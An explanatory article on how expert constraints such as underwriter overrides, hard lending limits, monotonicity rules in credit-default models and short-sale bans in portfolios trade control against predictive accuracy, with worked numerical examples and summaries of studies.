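# Human-in-the-loop design for automated financial decisions: when expert constraints improve control and when they reduce accuracy

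## How experts constrain automated financial decisions

Banks, lenders and investment firms use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much credit a customer may draw, which securities to hold and when to trade them. Most of these firms also let people restrict the models. For example, a credit officer may reverse a refusal, and analysts may exclude certain facts about a customer from a scoring model they build. Both are expert constraints, which are restrictions or changes that someone with knowledge of the field imposes on a model or its output. A human is "in the loop" when they can change or stop an automated decision before it takes effect.

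Human-in-the-loop design is the choice of who can constrain an automated system and at what points. Firms keep this power mainly for control, meaning the ability of the people responsible to determine in advance, change or stop what the system does. Some constraints also add transparency, because they make it easier for a reviewer, customer or supervisor to see why the system decided as it did. The concern is that constraints may reduce accuracy. A firm buys or builds a model because it expects better predictions than its staff can make, and every constraint moves the model away from the answer that the data alone would give. That change sometimes makes the predictions worse and sometimes improves them.

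### The path of one application

Take a nurse who applies online for a $12,000 car loan. She changed hospitals two months ago.

A lender's staff make choices that affect an applicant long before she applies. They pick the past loans the model learns from, decide how late a payment must be before a loan counts as bad, and exclude some inputs. They may also impose a monotonicity constraint, a rule that predicted risk may only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. Liu (2023), in *An integrated framework on human-in-the-loop risk analytics*, turns expert opinions of this kind into mathematical constraints when fitting a credit-risk model, so the finished model obeys them for every applicant.

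After the model scores the nurse's application, experts can also constrain how the lender uses the score. They set the cutoff for approval. They may add a few points to everyone's predicted risk when they expect a recession, or refuse anyone whose debts exceed a certain share of income, whatever the score. The OCC's *Installment Lending* (2016), a handbook for examiners at the US regulator of national banks, describes the arrangement that most large retail lenders use, in which software approves high scores and rejects low ones, and an employee called an underwriter judges the borderline cases.

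Suppose a model rates a nurse's loan application as borderline because two months with an employer looks like instability. The underwriter calls the hospital and learns that she left a temporary contract for a permanent job at higher pay. If the underwriter then departs from the model's recommendation, the OCC would call this an override. It distinguishes low-side overrides, which approve applicants below the cutoff, from high-side overrides, which refuse applicants above it. A lending scenario in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the officer much more authority, including the final decision on every application and the power to pause the system if the officer finds systematic bias.

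Before paying out an approved loan, the lender may also check it against a hard limit that the person operating the system cannot dismiss, such as $50,000 on any car loan or $5 million on a day's new lending. The limit contains the damage when an earlier step has failed, for example because of a mistyped amount or a broken data feed, so it applies however creditworthy the nurse is. Trading firms cap the size of orders for the same reason. A warning that the operator can click away is a much weaker safeguard.

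The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure whether a person or a machine is in charge. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) reserve it for systems in which the machine decides and people guide it, such as fraud detection. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides with the machine's support, such as investment advice. A lender that sends only borderline cases to underwriters uses both arrangements, and a person may never review most of its applications. Upstart (2026), a US lending marketplace, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its part. Experts can influence those lending decisions only through rules written in advance.

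### Why keep these powers, and why not

The nurse's case shows the most familiar reason for expert control, which is that people know things missing from the data. Much of this knowledge is soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record as data, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the story behind a lawsuit.

Experts can also react to conditions absent from the model's training data. Credit scoring assumes that future borrowers will behave like past ones, and the OCC warns that this assumption becomes less reliable as the economy shifts or a marketing campaign attracts different applicants. A manager who hears that the town's largest employer is closing can tighten lending the same day, whereas the model won't reflect the change until borrowers miss payments and someone retrains it.

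A lender also cannot hand its legal duties to software, so someone on the staff must be able to answer for a decision and correct it. The lender usually has goals that the model was not trained on, too. For example, a model that predicts default over two years does not account for the benefit of keeping a valuable customer, or for how much the bank has already lent to employees of one factory. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, argue that machine learning adds value only when its users specify how a prediction bears on the decision and what payoffs the decision serves. If a lender has not done so, an expert's override may be the only way to take the missing goals into account.

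The expert may still be wrong in a particular case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who refuses an applicant whom the model rated, with some uncertainty, as low risk. The lender may have had information that the model lacked, or may have been prejudiced, and an observer can't tell which from the refusal alone. If such refusals affect one sex or ethnic group more often, human review harms the people it was supposed to protect.

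Incentives can distort judgment too. Loan officers have a reason to approve if their bonus depends on loan volume, and a reason to refuse if their manager counts only defaults, since nobody traces the good customers who went elsewhere. People also tire, and may give the sixtieth file of the day less thought than the first. Even when rested, they are inconsistent. Behavioural scientists call this inconsistency "noise", a term the economist Mullainathan uses for judges who treat the same type of case differently from one day to the next.

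These objections apply to some kinds of constraint more than others. Fatigue and daily inconsistency affect case-by-case overrides, whereas a rule that staff fix before training applies identically to every applicant. Prejudice can enter either way, although an auditor can at least read a written rule. However, a person reviewing a case can call the hospital for more information, which a written rule cannot do.

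### What accuracy means

Lenders often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank, and 1 means a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the ranking. As *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) notes, it measures how well a model separates borrowers but not by how much. The ranking matters to lenders because it determines a borrower's rating class, which drives the interest rate.

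A lender can make worse loans by using a model with a higher AUC. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives an example with ten applicants, of whom five would repay and five would default. Of the 25 possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, model A orders 20 correctly, for an AUC of 0.80, and model B orders 18 correctly, for 0.72. But the lender can fund only three loans, and A's top three applicants include a defaulter, while B's all repay. If a repaid loan earns $200 and a default loses $1,000, lending to A's top three loses $600 and lending to B's earns $600. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better in the lower part of the list, where this lender would not fund anyone.

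Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed, and it is separate from the ability to tell borrowers apart. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, reflects both, and lower is better. Suppose two of ten borrowers will default. A "flat" model gives all ten a 20% risk. A "sharp" model ranks the two defaulters as the riskiest but greatly exaggerates the risk of the eight who repay.

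| | Flat model | Sharp model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the two who default | 20% | 90% |
| Forecast for the eight who repay | 20% | 60% |
| Average forecast (true rate: 20%) | 20% | 66% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The perfect ranker has the worse Brier score. A standard decomposition, which Baranovski also uses, shows where the error comes from:

Brier score = average of (p − r)² + variance of outcomes − variance of r

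Here p is the forecast and r is the actual default rate among borrowers with that score. For the flat model the terms are 0 + 0.16 − 0, so all of its error comes from failing to separate borrowers. For the sharp model they are 0.29 + 0.16 − 0.16, so all of its error is miscalibration. An analyst can repair the sharp model, but not the flat one, by replacing each score with the actual default rate at that score. This keeps borrowers in the same order.

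The error costs money until someone corrects it. If a repaid loan earns $200 and a default loses $1,000, a loan is worth making only when the chance of default is below 200/1,200, or about 17%. A lender that applies this rule to the sharp model's raw forecasts refuses all ten applicants and earns nothing. It would have earned $1,600 by funding the eight safest.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) favours measures like the Brier score because they put ranking and calibration on one scale. Baranovski objects that the Brier score gives equal weight to every risk threshold, including those a given lender never uses. For a lender that knows its cutoff and costs, profit at that cutoff seems the better guide.

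The choice of measure also matters when judging constraints, so a claim that an adjustment did not affect accuracy means little unless it names the measure. For example, if an expert adds five percentage points to every forecast before a recession, AUC is unchanged, but the calibration, the Brier score and the list of people who get loans all change.

### How a constraint lowers or raises accuracy

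When data are limited, a model cannot reliably tell a useful signal from a chance pattern in the sample, so an expert who forbids the use of an input may improve the model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that extra data either help a model or, if they contain no useful signal, drop out without doing harm. If that were always true, forbidding an input could only make the model worse.

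Suppose a lender records whether people apply on a weekday or at the weekend. In the past, 5 of 100 borrowers who applied on a weekday defaulted, compared with 8 of 100 who applied at the weekend. An expert sees no reason for the difference and forbids the model to use the day. The model now predicts a 6.5% default rate for both groups.

If the expert is right and the true rate is 6.5% in both groups, the constraint has removed an error of 1.5 percentage points from each forecast. In that case, the unconstrained model was fitting chance variation. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 3.5 points between groups of this size, which is more than the 3-point gap in the data.

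The expert may instead be wrong. Perhaps weekend applicants are more often short of cash, and the true rates really are 5% and 8%. Because the rule excludes these rates, both forecasts stay about 1.5 points off however much data the lender gathers. With 10,000 borrowers in each group, an unconstrained model would typically be off by only about a quarter of a point, so the constraint would reduce accuracy and bring almost no benefit.

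An expert's rule can improve forecasts even when it is false, if data are scarce. The expected squared error of a forecast is its squared bias (the error that remains with unlimited data) plus its variance (the error due to chance). With true rates of 5% and 8% and n borrowers in each group, separate forecasts have no bias and an average variance of about 0.0606/n. The shared forecast has a squared bias of 0.015² = 0.000225, but pooling the groups halves the variance to about 0.0303/n. The two totals are equal at roughly 135 borrowers per group. With fewer borrowers, the expert's mistaken rule makes the lender's forecasts more accurate on average.

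This arithmetic assumes that future borrowers resemble past ones. If all 20,000 past loans date from a boom, forecasts based on them may be inaccurate in a recession. More data from the boom would not improve those forecasts, but an expert's rule about recessions might.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A lender has to compare decisions with outcomes to find out whether a constraint helped, but it sees repayment only on the loans it made. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses bail as its example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial.

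Past lending records are not enough to show whether a model would make better decisions than loan officers, because they don't include whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 applicants, and 3 of the 60 default. A new model run on the same 100 files also approves 60: 50 whom the officers approved, of whom 1 defaulted, and 10 whom the officers refused. The model's approvals would have led to anywhere from 1 default, if all 10 had repaid, to 11, if none had, compared with the officers' 3. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty in a microlending project, where he could check the model when it was stricter than the loan officers but not when it was more lenient.

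Overrides make this worse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a lender refuses people only on recorded facts, analysts can use approved applicants with similar records to estimate how the refused would have behaved. Statisticians call the refused applicants' unknown outcomes "missing at random" in this case. The estimate becomes unreliable when officers refuse people for reasons outside the model's data, such as a court judgment, because the approved applicants with similar records may have no such judgment against them. The outside knowledge that can make an override valuable therefore also makes the model harder to test.

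Random assignment would let the lender estimate how many of the 40 refused applicants would have defaulted. It could choose 10 of them by lot and lend to them. If 3 default, its best estimate is that 30% of the refused applicants would have done so. Ten loans give only a rough estimate, but the officers' judgment does not bias it. At the prices used earlier, the test would cost the lender $1,600.

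A lender can also randomise the way it decides. For example, a lottery could assign 100 applicants to officers working alone and another 100 to officers with a model. Suppose each group approves 60 applicants, of whom 5 default in the first group and 3 in the second. Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would default if they got a loan, but the lottery makes that number, T, the same on average in both. The officers working alone refused T − 5 applicants who would have defaulted, and the assisted officers refused T − 3, which is two more. Since each group refused 40 people, the assisted officers also refused two fewer who would have repaid. T cancels out, so the lender learns the difference between the two methods but not how many mistakes either made in total. A real test needs far more than 200 applicants, because with so few, chance could easily produce a gap of two.

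D'Amour, explaining a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, adds two qualifications. A borrower's repayment must depend only on getting the loan, not on who or what approved it. The experiment, which compares officers with and without the model, gives only a range for how the model would do by itself, because the model might approve people whom the officers refused in both groups.

Many banks already have a procedure that could accommodate such a trial. The OCC describes lenders that test a "challenger" strategy on some accounts while keeping the existing "champion" strategy on the rest. Unless the lender assigns accounts at random, the two groups of borrowers may differ from the start.

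## Fixing the direction of effects in credit-default models

A lender can test a monotonicity constraint more easily than most other expert constraints. An analyst fits the same model to the same past loans with and without the constraint, then compares the two versions on borrowers left out of both fits. The records still cover only people who got credit, so the selective labels problem remains. But the comparison isolates the effect of the constraint among those people, which is hard to do for an underwriter's overrides.

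Let x be an input such as the number of late payments, z all the other facts about a borrower, and f(x, z) the predicted probability of default. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, define a rising constraint as the requirement that

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′, for every z.

Because z is the same on both sides, the rule compares borrowers who differ only in x. It also allows equality, so a model that does not use late payments satisfies it.

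### How software enforces the rule

The rule is simplest to impose on a logistic regression, a standard method for building credit scorecards, because each input has one coefficient, whose sign gives the direction of the effect. The sign can be wrong when inputs are correlated. Income and home value tend to rise together, for example, so a regression may attribute the benefit of both to home value and give income a small positive coefficient, which implies that higher income increases the risk of default. An analyst can prevent this by requiring income's coefficient to be zero or below. If the unrestricted estimate is positive, the best permitted value is zero, and income drops out of the model. Liu calls a framework of this kind "constrained and partially regularized logistic regression", and acknowledges that the expert's input biases the model, in this case towards one that is easier to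 interpret and complies with regulation.

Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same value. One small tree predicts poorly, so the software adds hundreds more, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their values. Income may appear in many splits, combined with different inputs each time, so it has no single coefficient whose sign an analyst could fix. Predicted risk may fall, rise and fall again as income grows. To prevent this, the software has to enforce the direction of income's effect at every split in every tree.

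Suppose a lender has data on 1,000 past borrowers and requires that predicted risk never fall as late payments increase. The software first tests a split between the 800 borrowers with no late payments, of whom 40 defaulted (5%), and the 200 with at least one, of whom 30 defaulted (15%). The group with late payments has the higher default rate, as the rule requires, so the software keeps the split.

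The software then tests splitting the 200 late payers again. Of the 150 with one or two late payments, 24 defaulted (16%), and of the 50 with three or more, 6 did (12%). This split would make predicted risk fall as late payments increased, so the software rejects it and looks for another.

Home ownership divides the late payers well, since 3 of 100 homeowners defaulted, compared with 27 of 100 renters. The lender has set no direction for home ownership, so the split is allowed. However, a homeowner who has paid late would get a forecast of 3%, while one who has always paid on time gets 5%. To prevent this, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, passes down a bound from the first split. The bound is 10%, the midpoint of 5% and 15%. XGBoost keeps every later leaf for on-time payers at or below 10% and every later leaf for late payers at or above it, so the forecast for late-paying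 homeowners rises from 3% to 10%.

If the true default rate of these 100 borrowers is 3%, the constraint has overstated their risk by seven points, but if their low default rate was luck, the constraint may have corrected an error. A forecast of 5% would have satisfied the rule, so the midpoint is stricter than necessary here. However, the software can't yet determine whether a later split will raise the forecast for some of the on-time payers.

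In practice, leaves hold small corrections on a log-odds scale rather than default rates, but the test works the same way. Since every tree satisfies the constraint, so does their sum. LightGBM, another program, uses similar checks and bounds. A third, CatBoost, uses the same split condition at every branch on a given level of the tree and adjusts the leaf values after each round so that the whole model still satisfies the constraint.

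### The price of monotonicity

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much these constraints reduce accuracy on five public datasets, using all three programs. For each of the 15 combinations of dataset and program, he fitted a constrained and an unconstrained model to the same training data, with the same inputs, and searched the same range of settings for the best version of each. He chose the directions from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left inputs unconstrained where the direction was doubtful. On loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, he required predicted risk to fall with income and the FICO credit score, and to rise with the ratio of debt to income.

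His measure is the relative loss:

Price of monotonicity (AUC) = (AUC unconstrained − AUC constrained) / AUC unconstrained × 100%

For the Brier score, where lower is better, he reverses the subtraction:

Price of monotonicity (Brier) = (Brier constrained − Brier unconstrained) / Brier unconstrained × 100%

A positive price means that the constraint made the model less accurate. To see how far chance could explain a result, Koklev drew 1,000 random samples, with replacement, from each set of test borrowers and computed the price for each sample. Both models were tested on the same borrowers each time, so an unusually easy sample improved both models' results and had little effect on the price.

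The table shows averages across the three programs, except in the last column, which comes from a separate XGBoost test with every direction deliberately reversed.

| Dataset | Borrowers or firms | Inputs constrained | AUC loss | Brier score worsened by | AUC loss, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1.05 million | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
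| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance. The choice of program mattered less than the data. The average AUC loss was 0.9% for XGBoost and LightGBM and 0.6% for CatBoost. In a few cases the constrained model did slightly better. With CatBoost, for example, the Lending Club Brier score improved by 0.2%.

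Lending Club is also the only dataset on which Koklev tested the models on later loans, training them on loans from 2007 to 2015 and testing them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The expert's rule made hardly any difference either way, although it might be expected to help when borrowers change over time. These data may have little complex structure for a constraint to remove, since *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that transparent models with ten inputs performed about as well on Lending Club loans as a black-box benchmark.

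Expressing a loss as a percentage of AUC understates it, because random guessing already scores 0.5. If a constraint lowers AUC from 0.90 to 0.878, the loss is 2.4% of the AUC but 5.5% of the model's advantage over guessing.

### Why the Polish bankruptcies were expensive

The Polish data describe companies by 64 financial measures, most of them ratios, and 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt. Koklev fixed the direction of the effects of 41 measures. He suggests that the constraints may have made the forecasts less well calibrated, which would explain why the Brier score worsened so much more than the AUC. But the Brier score also reflects how well a model separates risky firms from safe ones, and he reports only the total. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases, fell by 14% to 16%. This suggests that the models became worse at finding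 failing firms, which recalibration could not fix.

His explanation for the large loss of accuracy is a conjecture. He argues that with so many constraints and only a moderate number of companies, the model may have lost more flexibility than the data could support, and that the loss may depend on the ratio of constrained inputs to sample size. He states this more firmly in his conclusion than in his discussion, but he did not test it by varying the number of constraints or the sample size.

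His German results don't fit the idea well. Four constraints for 1,000 borrowers is almost the same ratio as 41 for 10,503, yet the average AUC loss on the German data was 0.3%. The German test set has only 300 borrowers, so the true loss could be much larger. Still, a correct rule should normally help more when data are scarce.

A simpler possibility, which Koklev also mentions in general terms, is that some of the rules conflict with real patterns in the data. One of the 41 requires predicted risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity, on the reasoning that more debt means more risk. A company with $10 million of long-term debt and $5 million of equity has a ratio of 2. If losses then reduce its equity to minus $1 million, the company is insolvent on paper and its ratio becomes −10, but the rule forces the model to treat the new ratio as no riskier than the old one.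 Other inputs, such as equity as a share of assets, would still reveal the insolvency, so this rule alone probably does not explain the result. Refitting the model without the most doubtful rules would show how much they matter.

### When the expert is wrong

Reversing every direction raised the average AUC loss in Koklev's XGBoost models from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the average worsening of the Brier score from 3.0% to 11.0%. The largest AUC loss was 21.2%, on Give Me Some Credit. Chen and Ye obtained AUCs of about 0.80 on those data with neural networks. If XGBoost started from the same level, reversing the directions would lower its AUC to 0.63 and remove more than half of its advantage over random guessing.

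A reversed rule usually keeps the model from using an input well, rather than making it learn the opposite of the truth. If risk rises with late payments but the rule requires it to fall, the software rejects nearly every useful split on late payments, and the model must predict without them. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how much the model needed the affected inputs. On Give Me Some Credit, those included all three counts of late payments, the use of existing credit lines, income and the debt ratio, so the model had little other useful information.

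In the Polish data, by contrast, reversing the rules reduced accuracy only about 1.6 times as much as applying them as intended. Koklev takes this as a sign that constraints in any direction substantially reduce accuracy on these data. However, he also recommends that analysts reconsider constraints that reduce accuracy about as much as reversed ones do, and by that standard the Polish rules should be reconsidered.

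For a large lender, a correct rule hardly changes accuracy, but a wrong one can greatly reduce it. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of the full set of directions for Give Me Some Credit. The expected AUC loss is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 21.2%, or about 1.25%, roughly six times the loss if the rules were certain to be right. This overstates the risk, since experts seldom get every direction wrong at once. Still, it suggests that a lender with plenty of data should impose a rule for transparency or control rather than accuracy, and only where it is confident of the direction.

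A complete reversal is also easy to catch, because with 105,000 training borrowers an analyst can first fit an unconstrained model and plot its forecasts against the number of late payments. Mistakes about how an input works are harder to spot. Koklev requires predicted risk in the Taiwanese data to rise with a customer's credit limit, because a larger exposure is riskier. But banks also give larger limits to customers they trust, so a high limit could equally indicate a safe borrower. He advises leaving inputs such as age unconstrained, since risk may be high among both the young and the old.

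The way missing values are recorded can lead a model to contradict an expert who is right about the borrowers. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Intuit, an accounting software company that lends to small businesses. Intuit had recorded one input as zero for the roughly 85% of loans where it was missing, and only 7% of those loans went bad. Among loans with a small positive value, 62% went bad, and the rate fell steadily to 17% for the largest values. An expert who said that higher values mean lower risk would be right among businesses with a recorded value. But the jump from 7% to 62% could lead a model trained on the whole dataset to learn the reverse, and the lender would then give applicants the wrong reason for a refusal. Wang and colleagues recommend recording missing values in a separate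 input.

### Which borrowers gain and lose

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show which borrowers' forecasts changed. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2025) examined this by fitting XGBoost to Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints. The constraints pulled individual forecasts towards the average, so risky borrowers looked safer and safe borrowers looked riskier.

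In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, two members of the team, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso (2025), describe some of the borrowers who lost out. They had low predicted risk to begin with, and were often younger people with higher incomes. Higher earners can lose out even though a typical constraint prevents the model from treating extra income as a sign of risk. The constraints on all the inputs act together, so a borrower can lose more from one than she gains from another. Predicted risk also fell more sharply for some people who later defaulted than for people who repaid.

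That unevenness matters because the ranking and the AUC would stay the same if every forecast moved the same fraction of the way towards the average. A model ranks borrowers less well when defaulters' forecasts fall more than those of similarly rated borrowers who repay. Alonso-Robisco and colleagues say this would explain the constrained model's weaker performance.

The overall loss was small. de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso put it "in the second decimal" but don't name the measure. For each group of borrowers, they give the direction of the changes but not the size. If they mean AUC, the loss is still much larger than Koklev found on the same lender's loans, where a 0.1% drop from an AUC of 0.70 would be less than 0.001. Koklev constrained only three inputs, and a different choice of inputs and rules could explain the difference.

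Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. Whether that holds for a particular lender depends on its cutoff. Suppose the average default forecast is 20%, and the constraint moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards it. A lender that refuses anyone above 17% would now turn away an applicant whose forecast rises from 16.8% to 17.1%, and would approve nobody new, because everyone it used to refuse is still above 17%. With a cutoff of 25%, an applicant whose forecast falls from 25.4% to 24.9% would get a loan, and nobody would lose one. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would also charge its safest customers slightly more and its riskiest slightly less.

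### Compared with what?

A lender that already runs an unconstrained boosted model will lose a little accuracy by adding a monotonicity constraint, if its data resemble most of Koklev's. A lender that still uses a scorecard faces a different choice. A scorecard adds up points assigned to each range of an input, such as the length of a credit history. Scorecards usually obey monotonicity rules already, and Intuit's staff adjusted theirs by hand to ensure this.

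Wang and colleagues (2020) compared Intuit's scorecard with newer methods on loans made since 2017, which averaged $19,000. They used the K-S statistic, the largest gap between the share of bad loans and the share of good loans that a model places above any one risk score. XGBoost with monotonicity constraints reached 0.437, the scorecard 0.410, and a neural network 0.385. Intuit had started using the constrained model in July 2019.

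The constraint helped at Intuit. In a separate comparison that repeatedly split the data into five parts, constrained XGBoost had a K-S statistic about 8% higher and an AUC about 3% higher than unconstrained XGBoost. Dividing the new model's K-S statistic of 0.437 by 1.08 gives about 0.405, so without the constraint the model might have done no better than the old scorecard. This inference is rough because the two comparisons used different test procedures.

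Wang and colleagues suspect that the constraint reduced the influence of noise. Intuit's inputs came from bank transactions that could be duplicated or missing, and software identified the purpose of each one with only about 80% accuracy. An unconstrained model can easily fit the errors in such data. Koklev's inputs were mostly cleaner summaries of a borrower's finances, which may be why he rarely found a gain.

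Koklev did not test scorecards, and Intuit's constrained model beat both its unconstrained model and its scorecard. Neither study therefore shows a constrained model that loses to an unconstrained one but still beats a scorecard on the same loans. However, a loss of 0.1% or 0.2%, as on the large consumer datasets, would leave most of a lead like the one Intuit's model had over its scorecard.

### What a refused applicant can rely on

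A lender that constrains the effect of income in its model can assure a refused applicant that the model would not rate her as riskier if she earned more and nothing else changed. Without such constraints, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal may make no sense. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compared constrained and unconstrained models in four cases, and the unconstrained model produced nonsensical explanations for consumers in each one. For instance, an applicant might be told that she was refused because she had too few late payments.

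The assurance has three limits. First, it does not settle cases where inputs change in opposite directions. The nurse who changed hospitals has higher pay but only two months with her employer, so constraining both inputs would not determine whether her predicted risk goes up or down. Second, the rule permits equality, so a $5,000 raise might not change the predicted risk. Third, the assurance applies only to the inputs that experts chose to constrain, which were three out of eight in Koklev's Lending Club models.

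A monotonicity constraint also does not make a model with hundreds of trees readable. US law requires lenders to explain refusals, usually with standard reasons such as "level of delinquency on accounts". Intuit chose the reason using SHAP, a method that divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. It reported the reason linked to the input that contributed most. Wang and colleagues compared these reasons with the scorecard's. The main reason was the same for both models in about 52% of the riskiest tenth of loans and 42% of the safest tenth. Both models had monotonicity constraints, so an applicant could get a sensible-sounding reason from each and still not know which problem to fix first.

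A direction rule can also build a questionable distinction into every decision. For the Taiwanese card data, Koklev required that the model never rate single people as less risky than otherwise identical married people. A US lender could not lawfully score applicants that way, because federal law prohibits credit discrimination by marital status.

Rules that are sensible individually can still allow unreasonable predictions. Chen and Ye describe a hypothetical model in which predicted risk rises with the number of payments 30 to 59 days late and with the number more than 60 days late. The model predicts a 50% risk for a borrower with one of each, but 40% for a borrower with two payments more than 60 days late. This satisfies both rules, because each applies only to borrowers who differ in just one of the two counts. Yet the first borrower could lower her predicted risk by leaving the less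 overdue payment unpaid for another month.

An expert has to rank the inputs against each other, as well as fix their directions, to ensure that an additional serious payment delay always adds at least as much risk as an additional mild one. Chen and Ye built a neural-network model with these constraints for the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Its AUC was 80.2%, compared with 79.5% for an unconstrained network.

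## Weight limits and sign restrictions in portfolio choice

An investor who builds a portfolio from past returns usually has much less data for each quantity she estimates than a large consumer lender, so an expert's rule has more errors to correct. The most common rule is a ban on short sales. To sell a stock short, an investor borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price falls. A short position is a negative weight in the portfolio. Many investors also cap the weight of any one stock.

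*Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) notes that institutional or regulatory rules often prohibit short selling, so some investors must restrict portfolio weights. Others choose to impose limits because the portfolios their software produces look absurd.

### How estimates turn into extreme positions

The simplest case is the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of assets whose return varies least. If w is the list of weights, which must add up to 1, and S is the covariance matrix, the portfolio's variance is

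w′Sw = the sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × Sᵢⱼ over all pairs i and j.

The diagonal of S holds each asset's variance. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much two assets move together. The portfolio does not use expected returns, because they are very hard to estimate from past data.

In the minimum-variance portfolio, a small increase in any asset's weight adds the same amount to the portfolio's variance. A stock with high covariances adds too much, so the optimiser reduces its weight, below zero if necessary. A short position hedges the portfolio by gaining when the other holdings fall.

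Covariances are hard to estimate accurately for a large portfolio because there are so many of them. A covariance matrix for 500 stocks has about 125,000 distinct entries. Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, point out that even 900 months of returns supply fewer than four observations per entry, and investors commonly use only the last five years. By chance, some estimated covariances are far too high and others far too low. The optimiser shorts stocks with the highest estimated covariances and buys those with the lowest, so it tends to take its largest positions where the errors are largest.

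But extreme positions can also be correct. The economists Green and Hollifield argued in 1992 that they arise because one factor, the overall market, drives most stocks. Suppose one basket of stocks moves 0.8% for every 1% move in the market, and another moves 1.2%. An investor with $100 can cancel the market's effect by buying $300 of the first basket and shorting $200 of the second. If the true minimum-variance portfolio looks like that, a ban on short sales rules it out and should increase risk, but investors had found that such bans often reduced risk.

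### A false rule that lowers risk

Two assets are enough to show how both can be true. Asset A has an estimated variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%), asset B has 0.09 (30%), and their estimated covariance is 0.05. The minimum-variance weight on A is

(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.04 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.03 = 133%,

which leaves −33% for B. If the investor bans short sales, the best remaining choice is 100% in A and nothing in B.

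Suppose both variances are right but the true covariance is 0.042. The best portfolio is then 104% in A and −4% in B. The ban on short positions still rules out this portfolio, but it prevents a much larger mistake, the 33% short position.

| True covariance | True variance without the ban | True variance with the ban | Lowest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 0.0438 | 0.0400 | 0.0399 |
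| 0.050 | 0.0367 | 0.0400 | 0.0367 |

In the second row the estimate was exact, so the ban only deprives the investor of a good hedge. The two portfolios are equally risky at a true covariance of about 0.046. The ban helps below that figure, even though some short selling is still worthwhile in principle at any covariance above 0.04. Banning short sales therefore involves a trade-off between excluding the best weights and fitting the weights to noise in the estimate.

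### Limits as changes to the covariance matrix

Jagannathan and Ma proved that weight limits have the same effect on the portfolio as a particular change to the estimates. An investor who imposes limits gets the portfolio that she would have got with no limits from the adjusted matrix

S* = S + (d1′ + 1d′) − (l1′ + 1l′).

Here 1 is a column of ones, and l and d contain the multipliers on the lower and upper limits. A multiplier is zero if the limit makes no difference to a stock, and it grows with the risk reduction that the limit prevents. For stocks i and j, the formula adds dᵢ + dⱼ to their covariance and subtracts lᵢ + lⱼ.

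In the example, the investor holds only A. A's covariance with that portfolio is its own variance, 0.04, while B's covariance with it is 0.05. The difference, 0.01, is the multiplier on the ban for B, and the other multipliers are zero. The formula lowers the covariance between A and B from 0.05 to 0.04 and B's variance from 0.09 to 0.07. With those numbers, the unrestricted calculation gives (0.07 − 0.04) / 0.03, or 100% in A.

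If the true covariance is 0.042, the ban has moved that estimate close to the truth. But it has also moved the estimate of B's variance away from the truth, so the adjusted matrix is not better in every entry. Its usefulness depends on whether it leads to a better portfolio.

Statisticians call this kind of correction shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. A ban on short sales lowers the covariances of stocks that would otherwise get negative weights, and these tend to be the highest covariances. A cap raises the covariances of stocks that would otherwise get very large weights, and these tend to be the lowest. In a sample of 30 US stocks, however, Jagannathan and Ma found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the size of a covariance and the amount the ban took off it, so the ban is a crude form of shrinkage.

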